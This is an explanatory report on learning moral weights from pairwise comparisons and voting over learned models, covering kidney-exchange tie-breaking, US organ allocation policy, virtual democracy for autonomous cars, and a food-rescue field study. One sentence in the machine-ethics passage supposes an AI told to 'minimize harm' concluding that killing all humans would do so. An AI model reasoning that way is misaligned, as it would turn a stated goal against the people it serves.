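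The researchers also fitted a simpler version of the model, with one weight per attribute, but the published table of its scores seems to have a misprint. In this version, the score of a patient with two penalties must be the product of the scores for each penalty alone. The table gives a young patient 0.132 for past cancer and 0.291 for heavy drinking, which should make 0.038 for both together, but it prints 0.089 beside the patient with both. All the scores multiply correctly if the column follows the patients' identification numbers instead of the order of the rows. Heavy drinking then scores 0.132, past cancer 0.291 and old age 0.089, and both versions of the model rank all eight patients in the same order. Freedman and colleagues printed the column the same way in their 2018 conference version. This does not affect the simulations, which use the scores in the table above.

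### Scores that only break ties

The adapted software solves the matching problem twice. In the first round every transplant counts as 1, and the software records the largest possible number of transplants, Q. In the second round it looks for the set of swaps with the highest total score, but only among those that still reach Q:

maximise Σ s_c·x_c

subject to Σ n_c·x_c ≥ Q, with each pair in at most one cycle.

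Here n_c is the number of patients in cycle c, and s_c is the sum of their scores. In the pool of three pairs, suppose that patient 1 is 70 years old, patient 3 is 30, and both rarely drink and are otherwise healthy. Both possible swaps reach Q = 2, but patient 3 would add 1.000 to the total and patient 1 only 0.070, so the software picks the swap with patient 3.

The rule would do the same if the scores were almost equal. If the model predicts that a patient would win 55% of comparisons, that patient gets the kidney in every such tie. A narrow majority therefore becomes a fixed priority, and the minority's view has no effect on who gets the kidney.

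Freedman and colleagues limit the scores to ties because they never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two of one kind and three of another. Another of their examples, with four pairs, shows what could happen without the limit:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | AB |
| 2 | AB | O |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | A |

Pair 2 has the only donor of type O, whom everyone else needs. It can swap with pair 1, for two transplants, or join a cycle with pairs 4 and 3, for three. Patient 2 gets a kidney either way. Suppose patient 1 is the survey's ideal patient, with a score of 1.000, while patients 3 and 4 are the same except for a past skin cancer and score 0.236 each. If the software used only total score, it would choose patient 1 over patients 3 and 4, whose scores add up to only 0.472. The two-stage version always chooses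 the three transplants.

That priority for numbers comes from the researchers and the existing practice of exchanges, not from the respondents. Even though scores are used only to break ties, the software still has to compare sums of scores, because two solutions of the same size may differ in several patients at once. The survey cannot support this arithmetic, since respondents only compared one person with another.

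### What happened to the simulated patients

The team tested the rule on a simulated exchange. Its population resembled the US network's where data allowed, and the general American population otherwise. Every day some pairs joined and some left, and the software matched those it could. Each match went ahead with a probability of 0.5, since many matches in real exchanges fail for reasons such as a late medical problem or a surgeon rejecting the organ. The researchers ran the standard and the adapted software 20 times each, over five simulated years.

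In the simulation, both versions matched about 61.7% of the pairs that entered, so the adapted software's priorities did not noticeably reduce the number of transplants. They could have done so over time, because although the software finds as many transplants as possible on any given day, whom it matches today affects who is left to match tomorrow.

The standard software matched all eight kinds of patient about equally often, while the adapted software matched the top kind nearly twice as often as the bottom kind. Breaking ties can have a large effect because a patient who loses one tie goes back into the pool and can lose again.

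The effect of the adapted software depended on blood type. The researchers call a pair underdemanded if the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can take a kidney only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients, so these pairs are hard to match. Pairs 1, 3 and 4 in the example above are all underdemanded and depend on pair 2. In a second set of simulations, underdemanded pairs with high scores did much better under the adapted software, and those with low scores did much worse. For everyone else, the two versions made almost no difference. The new rule would barely affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but a similar patient of type O could wait much longer because of it.

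Freedman and colleagues leave open whether this counts for or against such a rule. They expect the pattern to hold in real exchanges and with better weights. That is plausible for the concentration on certain blood types, because the scarcity follows from which kidneys suit which patients. The size of the effect is less certain, since it depends on how often ties occur in a given pool.

In a last experiment, the team replaced the fitted scores with nearly equal ones that kept only the order, from 1 for the top kind of patient and 0.999 for the next down to 0.993 for the bottom kind. In principle, this can change a decision. Suppose one solution saves a patient of the top kind and one of the bottom kind, while another saves two of the second kind. The first solution has the higher total under the fitted scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second has the higher total under the nearly equal scores,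 1.998 to 1.993. Such cases must have been rare or evened out, because the two versions matched each kind of patient in very similar proportions. Other sets of scores with the same order gave similar results.

To break ties, then, the software needs only the public's ranking of the eight patients. This makes the method more robust, because it doesn't depend on reading a score of 0.236 as the value of a life. The finding does not extend to a rule that could give up a transplant for a higher score. With four pairs, such a rule would save patient 1 alone if it used the fitted scores, but patients 3 and 4 if it used the nearly equal ones.

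### What a real exchange would need

Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. A real policy would need finer age categories than "30 or 70", and medical experts would have to help choose which characteristics count. The people making the judgments should be able to get advice, for instance on the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. The survey respondents had no such help and may not have represented the general population. The researchers want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part, but do not know the right mix. They note that medical training is not especially useful for deciding how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

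They claim that no fundamental technical obstacle remains. The study supports this for the software, but it provides much less evidence that the survey answers should guide it. In their list of conditions, they largely admit that this harder part is still to be done.

The researchers also present the study as a general model for machine ethics that combines two approaches. The top-down approach gives a computer a moral theory to apply, but a computer given a rule such as "Minimize harm" could conclude that killing all humans would do so in the long run. In the bottom-up approach, the computer learns from examples of human judgment, roughly as a child might, but it may pick up superficial features that happen to predict the examples, and nobody can check its reasons. In the kidney study, people first say which features are morally relevant, which rules out such things as the colour of a patient's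 shirt. The computer then learns how much the remaining features count, so anyone can see why one patient ranks above another.

The theory in this hybrid provides little more than a list of relevant features, which excludes some reasons but doesn't limit how much weight the others can have. The researchers think the method suits narrow fields in which the relevant features are clear. Those features may be less clear in kidney allocation than they suggest, since ten of their respondents said policy should not use age, the most heavily weighted of the three attributes.

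### The American transplant network's own comparisons

The United States later held its own pairwise comparison exercise, for kidneys from deceased donors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national allocation rules, was planning a system called continuous distribution. The existing rules sort patients into classes with hard boundaries, such as those inside and outside a certain distance from the donor. The new system would give every patient a single score based on several attributes, and OPTN wanted to know how much each attribute should count.

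*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people compared eight attributes between 27 January and 23 March 2022. The attributes made 28 pairs, as at Duke, but the exercise otherwise differed from Duke's in almost every respect. A committee had chosen the attributes over more than a year, guided by federal law and regulations. Each imaginary patient had only one described property, such as being "extremely (biologically) difficult to match". Participants also rated how much more important one attribute was than the other, from 1 for equal to 9 for extremely important.

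Medical urgency, meaning that a patient could no longer get dialysis, came first, and living close to the donor hospital came last. Between them were expected survival after the transplant, difficulty of matching, being under 18, having once donated an organ, needing a kidney after a liver transplant, and time on the waiting list. Drinking and other behaviour were not among the factors, though one participant wanted to know whether an urgent patient's own conduct had contributed to the emergency.

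Another participant objected to comparing a child with an adult chosen for long expected survival, because a child would normally live longer. The objection applies to any exercise that isolates one attribute, since people make their own assumptions about the patient's other attributes. The Duke survey reduces this problem by describing three attributes at once, but doesn't eliminate it.

Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of participants, patients 10%, and the general public and others 1%, or about four people. Larkin tells the committee that the exercise is "not a public opinion survey" and that the overall figures lean towards the views of hospital staff. A second set of figures weights six groups of participants equally. The network asked the kinds of people whom Freedman and colleagues had wanted to involve, but the proportions depended on who chose to take part. It treated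 their answers as advice, which the committee would weigh with its own priorities and the law before choosing which policies to simulate.

Simulation played a larger part in the design after the exercise. In 2023 the network's board asked the committee to consider how a new policy would affect the number of donated kidneys that patients receive. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) describes a program that cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers simulated 50,000 policies and gave committee members a website to explore the results and balance several goals against each other. Members could then see how a set of weights would affect patients before choosing it, which participants in the 2022 exercise could not do.

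The work stopped in July 2025, when the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered a pause in all new work on continuous distribution. It wanted the network to deal first with organs that go to patients out of the order set by the existing rules. HRSA argues in *Modernization in Action* that known problems with current policy need attention before anyone develops a new one. The minutes of the kidney committee's meeting that month (OPTN, 2025) record the disappointment of one member, who thought that both efforts could proceed together and that continuous distribution would ease many of the problems.

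In August, HRSA representatives told the network's patient committee that the system might still come into use despite the pause (OPTN, 2025). The kidney committee still listed it as paused in November (OPTN, 2025). By January 2026 the network had drafted three proposals on out-of-sequence allocation, including a faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, but HRSA's *A Year in Review* describes them as still under review. The priorities that participants expressed in 2022 had therefore not become kidney policy by then.

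Continuous distribution is further along for lungs, which the network has allocated this way since 9 March 2023, according to HRSA's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*. In mid-2026, HRSA announced a public comment period on changes to the lung policy. Kidney exchange has its own rules, which continuous distribution would not replace. The kidney committee's 2025 project on those rules dealt with blood type matching and the re-evaluation of donors, but not the Duke team's question of who should win a tie.

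## Virtual democracy, a theory of letting learned models of people vote

Noothigattu and colleagues build a separate model of each voter. They point out that the kidney study instead pooled everyone's answers before the software had a tie to break, so it never held a vote. They intend their method as a last resort, for dilemmas that remain when every technical way of avoiding a crash has failed and the law does not dictate an answer.

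### From answers to a decision in four steps

First, each voter answers pairwise comparisons, ideally a few dozen. The researchers took the answers they used from the Moral Machine website and described each option with 23 attributes: the number of characters of each of 20 types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

In the learning step, a computer fits the Thurstone-Mosteller model to one voter's answers at a time. Suppose that a voter has made n comparisons and chose option X_j over option Z_j in comparison j. The computer looks for the list of weights β that maximises

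L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·(X_j − Z_j)), summed over the voter's n comparisons.

Here Φ(β·(X_j − Z_j)) is the probability the model assigns to the voter's actual answer. An answer with a probability of 84% adds −0.17 to the total, and one with a probability of 16% adds −1.83.

The summarisation step turns the N voters' lists of weights into one list by averaging them:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

Ideally, the summary model would produce each possible ranking as often as the voters' own models do on average. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to calculate weights that would do this, so they matched values instead of rankings. They prove that, for every option, the plain average of the voters' weights brings the summary model's value as close as possible to the average of the voters' values. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much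 two probability distributions differ. The computer does all this in advance because a car in an emergency would not have time to run a million models.

To make a decision, the car calculates β̄·x for each available option x and picks the option with the largest result. In an invented example with two voters and two attributes, Voter 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to each life saved and 0.2 to sparing people who are crossing legally. Voter 2 gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the average weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

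| Option | Value to voter 1 | Value to voter 2 | Value in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: save three jaywalkers | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| B: save two people crossing legally | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| C: save one person crossing legally | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Voter 1 prefers A and voter 2 prefers B, so counting first choices would give a tie. The summary model picks A because A's lead with voter 1 is larger than B's lead with voter 2. Since the answers don't record strength of feeling, the size of each lead can only come from how consistently the voter answered. A voter whose answers follow a strict pattern gets larger weights and so affects the average more than one who wavers, which bears on what averaging does to minorities.

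### Why almost any voting rule would agree

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that picking the option with the largest number gives the same result as an election under almost any voting rule, as long as the voters are the ones that the summary model describes.

The summary model is a random utility model, so it can rank the same options differently each time. The researchers treat the probability of each ranking as the share of imaginary voters who hold it. If the model produces the ranking a, b, c 35% of the time, then 35% of the voters hold that ranking. Running an election among these voters directly would be slow, because ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings and even the probability of a single one can be hard to compute.

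The way around this is a relation that the researchers call swap-dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged and everything else left in place. One of their examples, put in terms of 100 voters, meets this condition:

| Ranking with a above b | Voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Voters |
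|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35 | b, a, c | 35 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 10 |
| c, a, b | 10 | c, b, a | 0 |

No row favours b, so a swap-dominates b. Swap-dominance is a much stronger condition than a majority. If one more voter ranked them b, c, a, then a would still beat b, by 55 votes to 46, but would no longer swap-dominate it.

The theorem concerns voting rules that are monotonic and neutral. A rule is monotonic if moving a winner up in some voters' rankings cannot make that winner lose or make a losing option win. A rule is neutral if it treats all options alike, so that swapping two options on every ballot swaps their results.

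Suppose a rule with both properties picks b and rejects a, given these 100 voters' rankings. Let the ten voters in the bottom row, the only uneven row in the table, move b above a, so that their ranking becomes c, b, a. Monotonicity requires that b still wins and a still loses, because b has only moved up. But the new electorate is the old one with a and b exchanged, so neutrality requires that a now wins and b loses. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can pick b and reject a. The general proof does the same with every uneven pair of rankings.

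In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, every option's value varies by the same amount around its average, so an option with a higher average swap-dominates any option with a lower one. This yields the theorem that, under every rule that is monotonic, neutral and gives all voters the same say, the option with the highest average value in the summary model wins or ties for first place. Such rules include plurality, which counts only first choices; the Borda count; and Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each option beats head to head. The car can therefore choose by computing one weighted sum for each option, without any ballots. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) arrives at the same winner from other definitions of dominance, one of which requires only a majority.

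The summary model also prevents the winner from changing when losing options drop out, a known problem with voting rules. In another of the researchers' examples, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. For every two voters, one from each half, the Borda count gives x six points and y five, so x wins. Without u and v, y gets three points and x two, so y wins. A car with this fault might spare a different group because of an option it would never choose. Under the summary model, the Borda count and Copeland's rule cannot behave this way, because an option's average value does not depend on the alternatives.

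All of this applies to the imaginary electorate, after averaging has replaced the real voters' models. For the two voters above, every rule in the theorem accepts A under the summary model, although the voters' own rankings tie A with B under both plurality and the Borda count. The researchers still decide how to combine conflicting views when they choose to average the weights, and the choice of voting rule then no longer matters.

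### What the tests measured

The first tests used invented voters, whose true weights the researchers knew. They gave each of 20 voters random weights for ten attributes, used the Thurstone-Mosteller model to generate answers, and had the computer learn the weights back from the answers. They then held Borda elections between five options, with the true models and with the learned ones, and counted how often the same option won. With 30 comparisons per voter, the winners matched 84.3% of the time, and with 100 comparisons 92.4%. In further tests, the researchers changed one part of the set-up at a time:

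| Set-up | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 attributes, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 attributes | 74.6% | 88.2% |

More voters help, presumably because errors in individual models partly cancel out. Adding attributes makes the task harder, because the computer has to estimate more weights from the same number of answers. These are best-case figures, since the answers came from the same kind of weighted-sum model that the computer then fitted.

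The researchers tested averaging separately, using the true weights so that learning errors could not affect the results. The summary model chose the winner of the Borda election more often as the number of voters grew, up to 93.9% of the time.

They then used real data from the Moral Machine. They fitted weights for 1,303,778 visitors, who had made 18,254,285 comparisons, and averaged those weights into a summary model. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the model agreed with a Borda election 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% of the time when there were ten.

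To produce each ballot in that election, the computer drew a voter at random and then drew a ranking from that voter's learned model. The 98.2% therefore measures how little averaging the models changes the outcome, not how often the system chooses what people would choose. If the models were wrong about every voter, the summary could still agree with them almost perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that they could not repeat their learning test on this data because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would choose together. They could have held back a few of each person's answers and checked whether the model predicted them, but they don't report doing so.

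### Fourteen answers for 23 weights

That check is worth having because the data hold about 14 comparisons per voter, while each voter's model has 23 weights. One attribute, the total number of characters, is the sum of 20 others, but that still leaves 22 weights to learn. With fewer answers than weights, there are usually infinitely many sets of weights that fit every answer perfectly.

In that situation, the function L(β) has no maximum. If a voter always spares the larger group, a weight of 1 for each extra person makes those answers likely, a weight of 2 makes them likelier, and every further increase makes them likelier still. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied this problem in logistic regression, a close relative of the Thurstone-Mosteller model. They proved that once the number of weights passes a sharp threshold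 relative to the number of observations, best-fitting weights almost certainly don't exist. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends the result to a wide range of models with two possible outcomes. Both results assume large data sets and attributes with particular distributions, so they do not transfer exactly to 14 dilemmas about car crashes, but a voter with more weights than answers is an extreme case of the same problem.

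Statisticians often deal with this problem by adding a penalty for large weights. Noothigattu and colleagues describe no penalty or other safeguard, even in the full version of their paper. Some voters' weights may therefore depend on when the computer stopped searching, and voters with very large weights would have more influence on the average.

The researchers concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for truly accurate models of individual voters. They also concede that visitors may be poorly informed or may not think for long, but they believe much of the resulting noise cancels out when the system combines the models. That is plausible for the average weights, since more than a million people judged randomly generated dilemmas. It does not make the 98.2% more informative, though, because the test assumes the individual models are correct.

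To address the shortage of comparisons, they point to a later method by some of the same researchers. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) assume that the weights of people in a group vary around a shared average, and they estimate the average and the individual weights together. The model can also learn that some weights are correlated. For instance, it can infer that someone who cares a lot about saving babies probably cares about saving pregnant women too, even if none of that person's dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

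The team tested the method by training the model on eight of each visitor's first 13 answers and having it predict the other five. Predictions improved steadily as the group grew from 4 people to 128. A version that treated each person separately, as the voting paper does, did not improve as people were added. Visitors also took longer over dilemmas that the model rated as close, which suggests that the model captures some of the real difficulty of the choices.

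Sharing information in this way is a drawback for a system that claims to let individuals vote, because the model fills the gaps with the group's views when someone has given few answers. A person with unusual opinions may therefore end up with a virtual voter that is more conventional than they are.

### Voting with imperfect predictions

A charity choosing who receives a food donation has more time to decide than a car with failed brakes, and it has a few dozen voters to consult instead of a million. Kahng and colleagues therefore leave out summarisation, a step they say may significantly reduce accuracy. Each time a donation comes in, every voter's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Without a summary model, the theorem about swap-dominance no longer applies, and different rules can pick different winners.

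To choose between rules, the researchers ask which of them would give the same result on the predicted rankings as on people's true rankings. The answer depends on what kind of errors the predictions contain. The researchers use the Mallows model, which usually describes many people's imperfect guesses at one correct ranking. In their version, every voter has a true ranking of their own, and the computer makes the imperfect guess. The probability that it predicts a particular ranking is

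φ^d / Z,

where d is the number of pairs of options that the predicted and the true ranking put in opposite orders, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The closer φ is to 0, the better the predictions. Take a voter whose true ranking is a, b, c, and let φ be ½. The computer predicts the right ranking 38% of the time, each of the two rankings with one pair reversed 19% of the time, and the completely reversed ranking about 5% of the time.

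Researchers cannot observe φ directly, but they can measure how often a model correctly predicts a voter's pairwise comparisons, which was about 90% of the time in the food project. To convert this figure into a value of φ, they must assume how far apart the compared options were in the voter's true ranking, because neighbours are easier to confuse. If the 90% came from comparing neighbours, φ would be about 0.11. If it came from comparing a voter's first choice with the tenth, the researchers' formula gives a φ of about 0.71, which means much noisier rankings. They use κ for the position of the option compared with the first choice, which is 10 in this example, and prove their result for any value of κ. They admit that the spacing varies between real comparisons.

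Their main theorem is that the Borda count is robust to these errors. If one option's average Borda score per voter exceeds another's by a large enough gap under the true rankings, the probability that the predicted rankings reverse the two is at most ε^n, where n is the number of voters and ε can be as small as one likes if the gap is wide enough. The required gap grows in proportion to κ log κ, only slightly faster than κ itself.

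The proof relies on large mistakes being rare in the Mallows model. The probability that a voter ranks an option at least s places too high is at most φ^s/(1 − φ), which shrinks quickly as s grows. The same bound applies to ranking it too low. Each misplaced position changes the option's Borda score from that voter by one point. For the average score to be off by at least s points, the errors of all n voters must add up to at least n·s points in the same direction, which becomes exponentially less likely as n grows. Two options that are 2s points apart can switch order only if at least one of their averages is off by at least s.

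### Where majority comparisons fail

Kahng and colleagues prove a negative result for pairwise-majority consistent voting rules, which include Copeland's rule and the Kemeny and Schulze methods. If the majorities between all pairs of options form a ranking without cycles, such a rule must return that ranking.

A small version of their construction shows what can go wrong. Of 1,000 voters, 550 rank three options a, b, c, and 450 rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b, so a pairwise-majority consistent rule puts a first. A computer then predicts these rankings with φ = ½. For the 550 voters, a and b are neighbours, so the predictions reverse them a third of the time, leaving about 367 votes for a over b. For the other 450, a and b are at opposite ends of the ranking, so the predictions reverse them only 24% of the time, which gives a about 107 more votes. Its expected total is 474 of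 1,000, so b now has the majority.

The predictions follow the same rule for every voter, but a loses more votes than it gains because its supporters rank b a close second. Adding voters in the same proportions makes the wrong majority more likely, and with millions of voters it would be practically certain. The theorem establishes that electorates like this exist for any φ and any number of options from three upwards, but not how common they are.

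The prediction errors would not have changed the Borda count's result here, but only because it puts b first even with the true rankings, by 1,450 points to 1,100. A robust rule gives the same result with and without prediction errors, but many people might still reject that result. Someone who thinks that 550 voters out of 1,000 should get their first choice would object to b winning, however reliably the Borda count selects it. Kahng and colleagues say that their two theorems are not directly comparable, since the rules use different kinds of score.

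They also tested the Borda count in simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, sizes at which the theorem's guarantees may not be informative. When all the true rankings were variations on one common order and φ was 0.3 or less, the predictions never reversed any pair of options. With more noise, reversals became common among options with nearly equal scores but quickly disappeared as the gap in scores widened. The researchers found the same pattern when they divided the voters between two opposite orders. They did not run the simulations for any other rule. They like the Borda count because it is robust and easy to explain.

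### How much depends on the errors being independent

The simulations draw their errors from the Mallows model, so they cannot show whether real prediction errors follow it. The researchers justify the model on the grounds that their computers learn from pairwise comparisons and the Mallows model counts the pairs ranked in the wrong order. That is a sensible reason, but the proof also assumes that each voter's errors are independent of everyone else's and that φ is the same for all voters.

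Real models can easily violate both assumptions. If recipients differ in some way that matters to people but isn't among the attributes, no voter's model will account for it, and the mistakes will tend to favour the same recipients. Averaging over more voters would not correct these mistakes. Predictions may also be less accurate for some kinds of people than for others, and an overall accuracy of 90% would not reveal the difference.

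Two recent papers tested predicted votes against real ones. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained language models on the policy choices of half of a group of 267 Brazilian volunteers, and the best model predicted 76.7% of the other half's choices. All the models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives', and those of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, compared several ways of predicting missing votes in 14 online consultations, including a language model tested on three of them. A method's accuracy on single votes explained only about 5% of the variation in how well it preserved the proposals' overall approval rates. No method kept 95% of the approval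 rates within a plausible range in any consultation. In a small illustrative example from the paper, 75% of the predictions are correct, but a popular proposal's approval rate falls from 80% to 40% because the errors are concentrated on it.

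## WeBuildAI, a field study with a food charity

A dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue has to find recipients for more than 100 donations on a busy day. Volunteers can claim a delivery on the charity's app only once the dispatcher has found an organisation to take the food. In *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe how the dispatcher phones one organisation after another until one accepts. The order of the calls depends on the dispatcher's experience rather than a fixed rule.

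Under this system, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues say nobody planned this. Dispatchers often did what was convenient and tended to remember the organisations they had used recently. The charity wanted software that would reduce dispatchers' workload and spread the food more evenly. But its staff were unsure how to balance equity (more food for recipients in greater need) against efficiency (shorter drives). The two aims conflict because donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may be in a wealthy area too.

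### Building a model of each participant

The researchers recruited all three staff members who oversaw the charity's matching and invited other people through its mailing list. Eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors joined. One couple answered together and is counted as a single volunteer, so 24 people produced 23 models. The researchers paid participants $10 an hour.

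The attributes came from the team's earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders. The researchers kept the ones that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed:

- the driving time from the donor
- the number of clients the organisation serves
- the poverty rate, the median income and the access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation
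- the number of donations it received in the past three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat

They left out each organisation's type and address, which might hint at its clients' race, gender or age. Interviewees also cared about how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but that is not among the eight attributes.

In the first session, each participant spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipient organisations while thinking aloud. In one pair, for example, one organisation might be ten minutes away in a middle-income area and the other 30 minutes away in a poor area. The researchers treated the answers as opinions about what would do the most good for society, not what would benefit the participant. They fitted the Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers.

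Several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones. The model's weighted sum could not represent this preference, because a single weight for size can only favour one end of the scale. When the researchers added squared terms, the model captured the shape of these preferences better but predicted answers slightly worse, probably because it had more weights to learn. They kept the simple version, which was also easier to explain.

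In the second session, participants wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each attribute. They tried the rule on three to five comparisons and adjusted it. This helped some of them notice inconsistencies. One volunteer, V1, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. Afterwards, 13 participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

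Before the third session, participants answered 50 new comparisons as a test. A researcher then showed them graphs of their two models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who completed all the sessions, ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule.

For the 14 people with published test results, the learned models correctly predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules 78%. Individual results varied widely. For one volunteer, the learned model was right only 56% of the time, little better than chance, while the written rule was right 80% of the time.

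The comparison also favoured the learned models. Lee and colleagues point out that many participants had retrained their model after writing their rule, so the model reflected their latest thinking. The test used pairwise comparisons, the same kind of question the models had been trained on. Even a rule that expressed someone's principles perfectly would score badly if that person departed from them in individual cases.

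### When the method of asking changed the answer

One staff member, F3, gave different priorities depending on how the researchers asked. The pairwise comparisons reminded her of her daily work, and she focused on practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote a rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She liked the written rule because it pushed her beyond her operational habits, but she chose the learned model because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

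R2, who directs a shelter and food pantry, instead chose his written rule, even though it predicted only 76% of his test answers and his learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he did not trust his own answers to the comparisons.

Many other participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations. R3, who works at a food pantry, found writing a rule easier because it took the emotion out of the decision, while V1 found rule-writing "robotic". Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages abstract and perhaps idealistic thinking, while comparisons draw attention to practical constraints.

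F3 and R2 show why predictive accuracy is not enough to determine which model represents a person better. R2's learned model accurately predicted judgments that he did not want to guide policy. Conitzer and colleagues had distinguished between predicting people's judgments and making those judgments coherent, and WeBuildAI let each participant choose between them. The Moral Machine and the Duke study used only choices between cases, so they could not show whether respondents would have endorsed the resulting weights.

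### Who got how much of the vote

Each model needed a weight before the Borda count could combine the models' rankings. The researchers asked participants whether all groups should have an equal say. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role.

On average, participants gave the staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Thirteen of 15 gave the staff the largest share, because the staff run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors the smallest or joint-smallest share, because donors have no part in the process once the food leaves their premises.

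The researchers split each group's share equally among its members. The table shows the result, along with an invented case in which the members of each group agree on how to rank three recipients, a, b and c:

| Group | Models | Votes for the group | Votes per model | Invented ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 | a, b, c |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 | b, c, a |
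| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | a, b, c |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | b, a, c |

Each vote gives two points to the recipient ranked first and one to the recipient ranked second. Recipient a gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 141 points, b gets 135 and c gets 24, so a wins. If every model had one vote, b would win by 37 points to 24. One staff member's model counts as much as those of about five recipient organisations or eight donors. The other models are also less able to cancel out an error in a staff member's model.

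The final algorithm kept the models of the eight people who dropped out, most of whom had attended only the first session. All three staff members and five of the six volunteers finished, but only five of the eight recipient representatives and two of the six donors did. Most of the donors' votes therefore came from models that those donors had never compared with a written rule.

### What the dispatcher sees

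The software gives the dispatcher a list of the 12 highest-ranked organisations, with three kinds of explanation. It highlights any attribute on which an organisation is in the top 10%, such as a high poverty rate. It shows the organisation's Borda score beside the highest possible score, which gives an idea of how much the models agree. It also shows each stakeholder group's average ranking of the organisation.

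The dispatcher makes the final decision, and almost all participants approved of this. F3 pointed out that a computer would never know that people at a particular organisation love peaches and make peach pies. R2 hoped that the recommendations would reduce favouritism among dispatchers. These benefits can conflict, because a dispatcher who is free to act on local knowledge can also keep calling the same few organisations.

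Seven participants wanted the screen to also show each group's first choice, because the 12 recommendations often left out every group's favourite. The Borda count can produce this result when it rewards options that many voters rank fairly high. Participants who had spent hours building a model might not recognise their own priorities in the list.

### A replay of 1,760 donations

To test the algorithm, Lee and colleagues ran it on the charity's records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. For each donation, they excluded organisations that could not take that type of food or were not open long enough that day. They then compared the algorithm's choices with those the dispatchers had made:

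| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the clients' neighbourhood | $42,255 | $40,275 |

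The Gini index measures inequality. It would be 0 if every organisation received the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation received them all. Choosing eligible recipients at random gave an index of 32, which Lee and colleagues consider close to the lowest possible. A rule that made organisations take turns could probably achieve a lower index, since random choice gives some organisations more donations than others by chance.

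The algorithm spread donations much more evenly without lengthening the typical drive. The shift towards poorer areas was smaller, about three percentage points in the median poverty rate. The Gini index also gives every organisation equal weight, although one participant's organisation served 20 people a month and another's served 500, so equal numbers of donations could still mean unequal amounts of food per person.

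A replay cannot show whether the organisations would have accepted the food. The dispatchers' allocations depended on who answered the phone and said yes, while the algorithm could assign food to any organisation that appeared eligible in the database. Some of the algorithm's advantage in both equality and distance may therefore be due to the fact that organisations could not refuse its assignments.

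Past data also cannot show whether volunteers would have made the new trips. In the records Shi and colleagues studied, from March 2018 to May 2019, nobody claimed 672 of 4,574 deliveries. Volunteers might be less willing to drive to some of the places the algorithm favours, even if the median distance is shorter. Dispatchers might also override the recommendations.

A randomised trial can measure such reactions. WeBuildAI has no such trial, but *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* describes one at the same charity, for software that chooses which volunteers to notify about a delivery. The developers first tested the software on past data, then showed in the trial that it significantly increased the share of deliveries that volunteers claimed.

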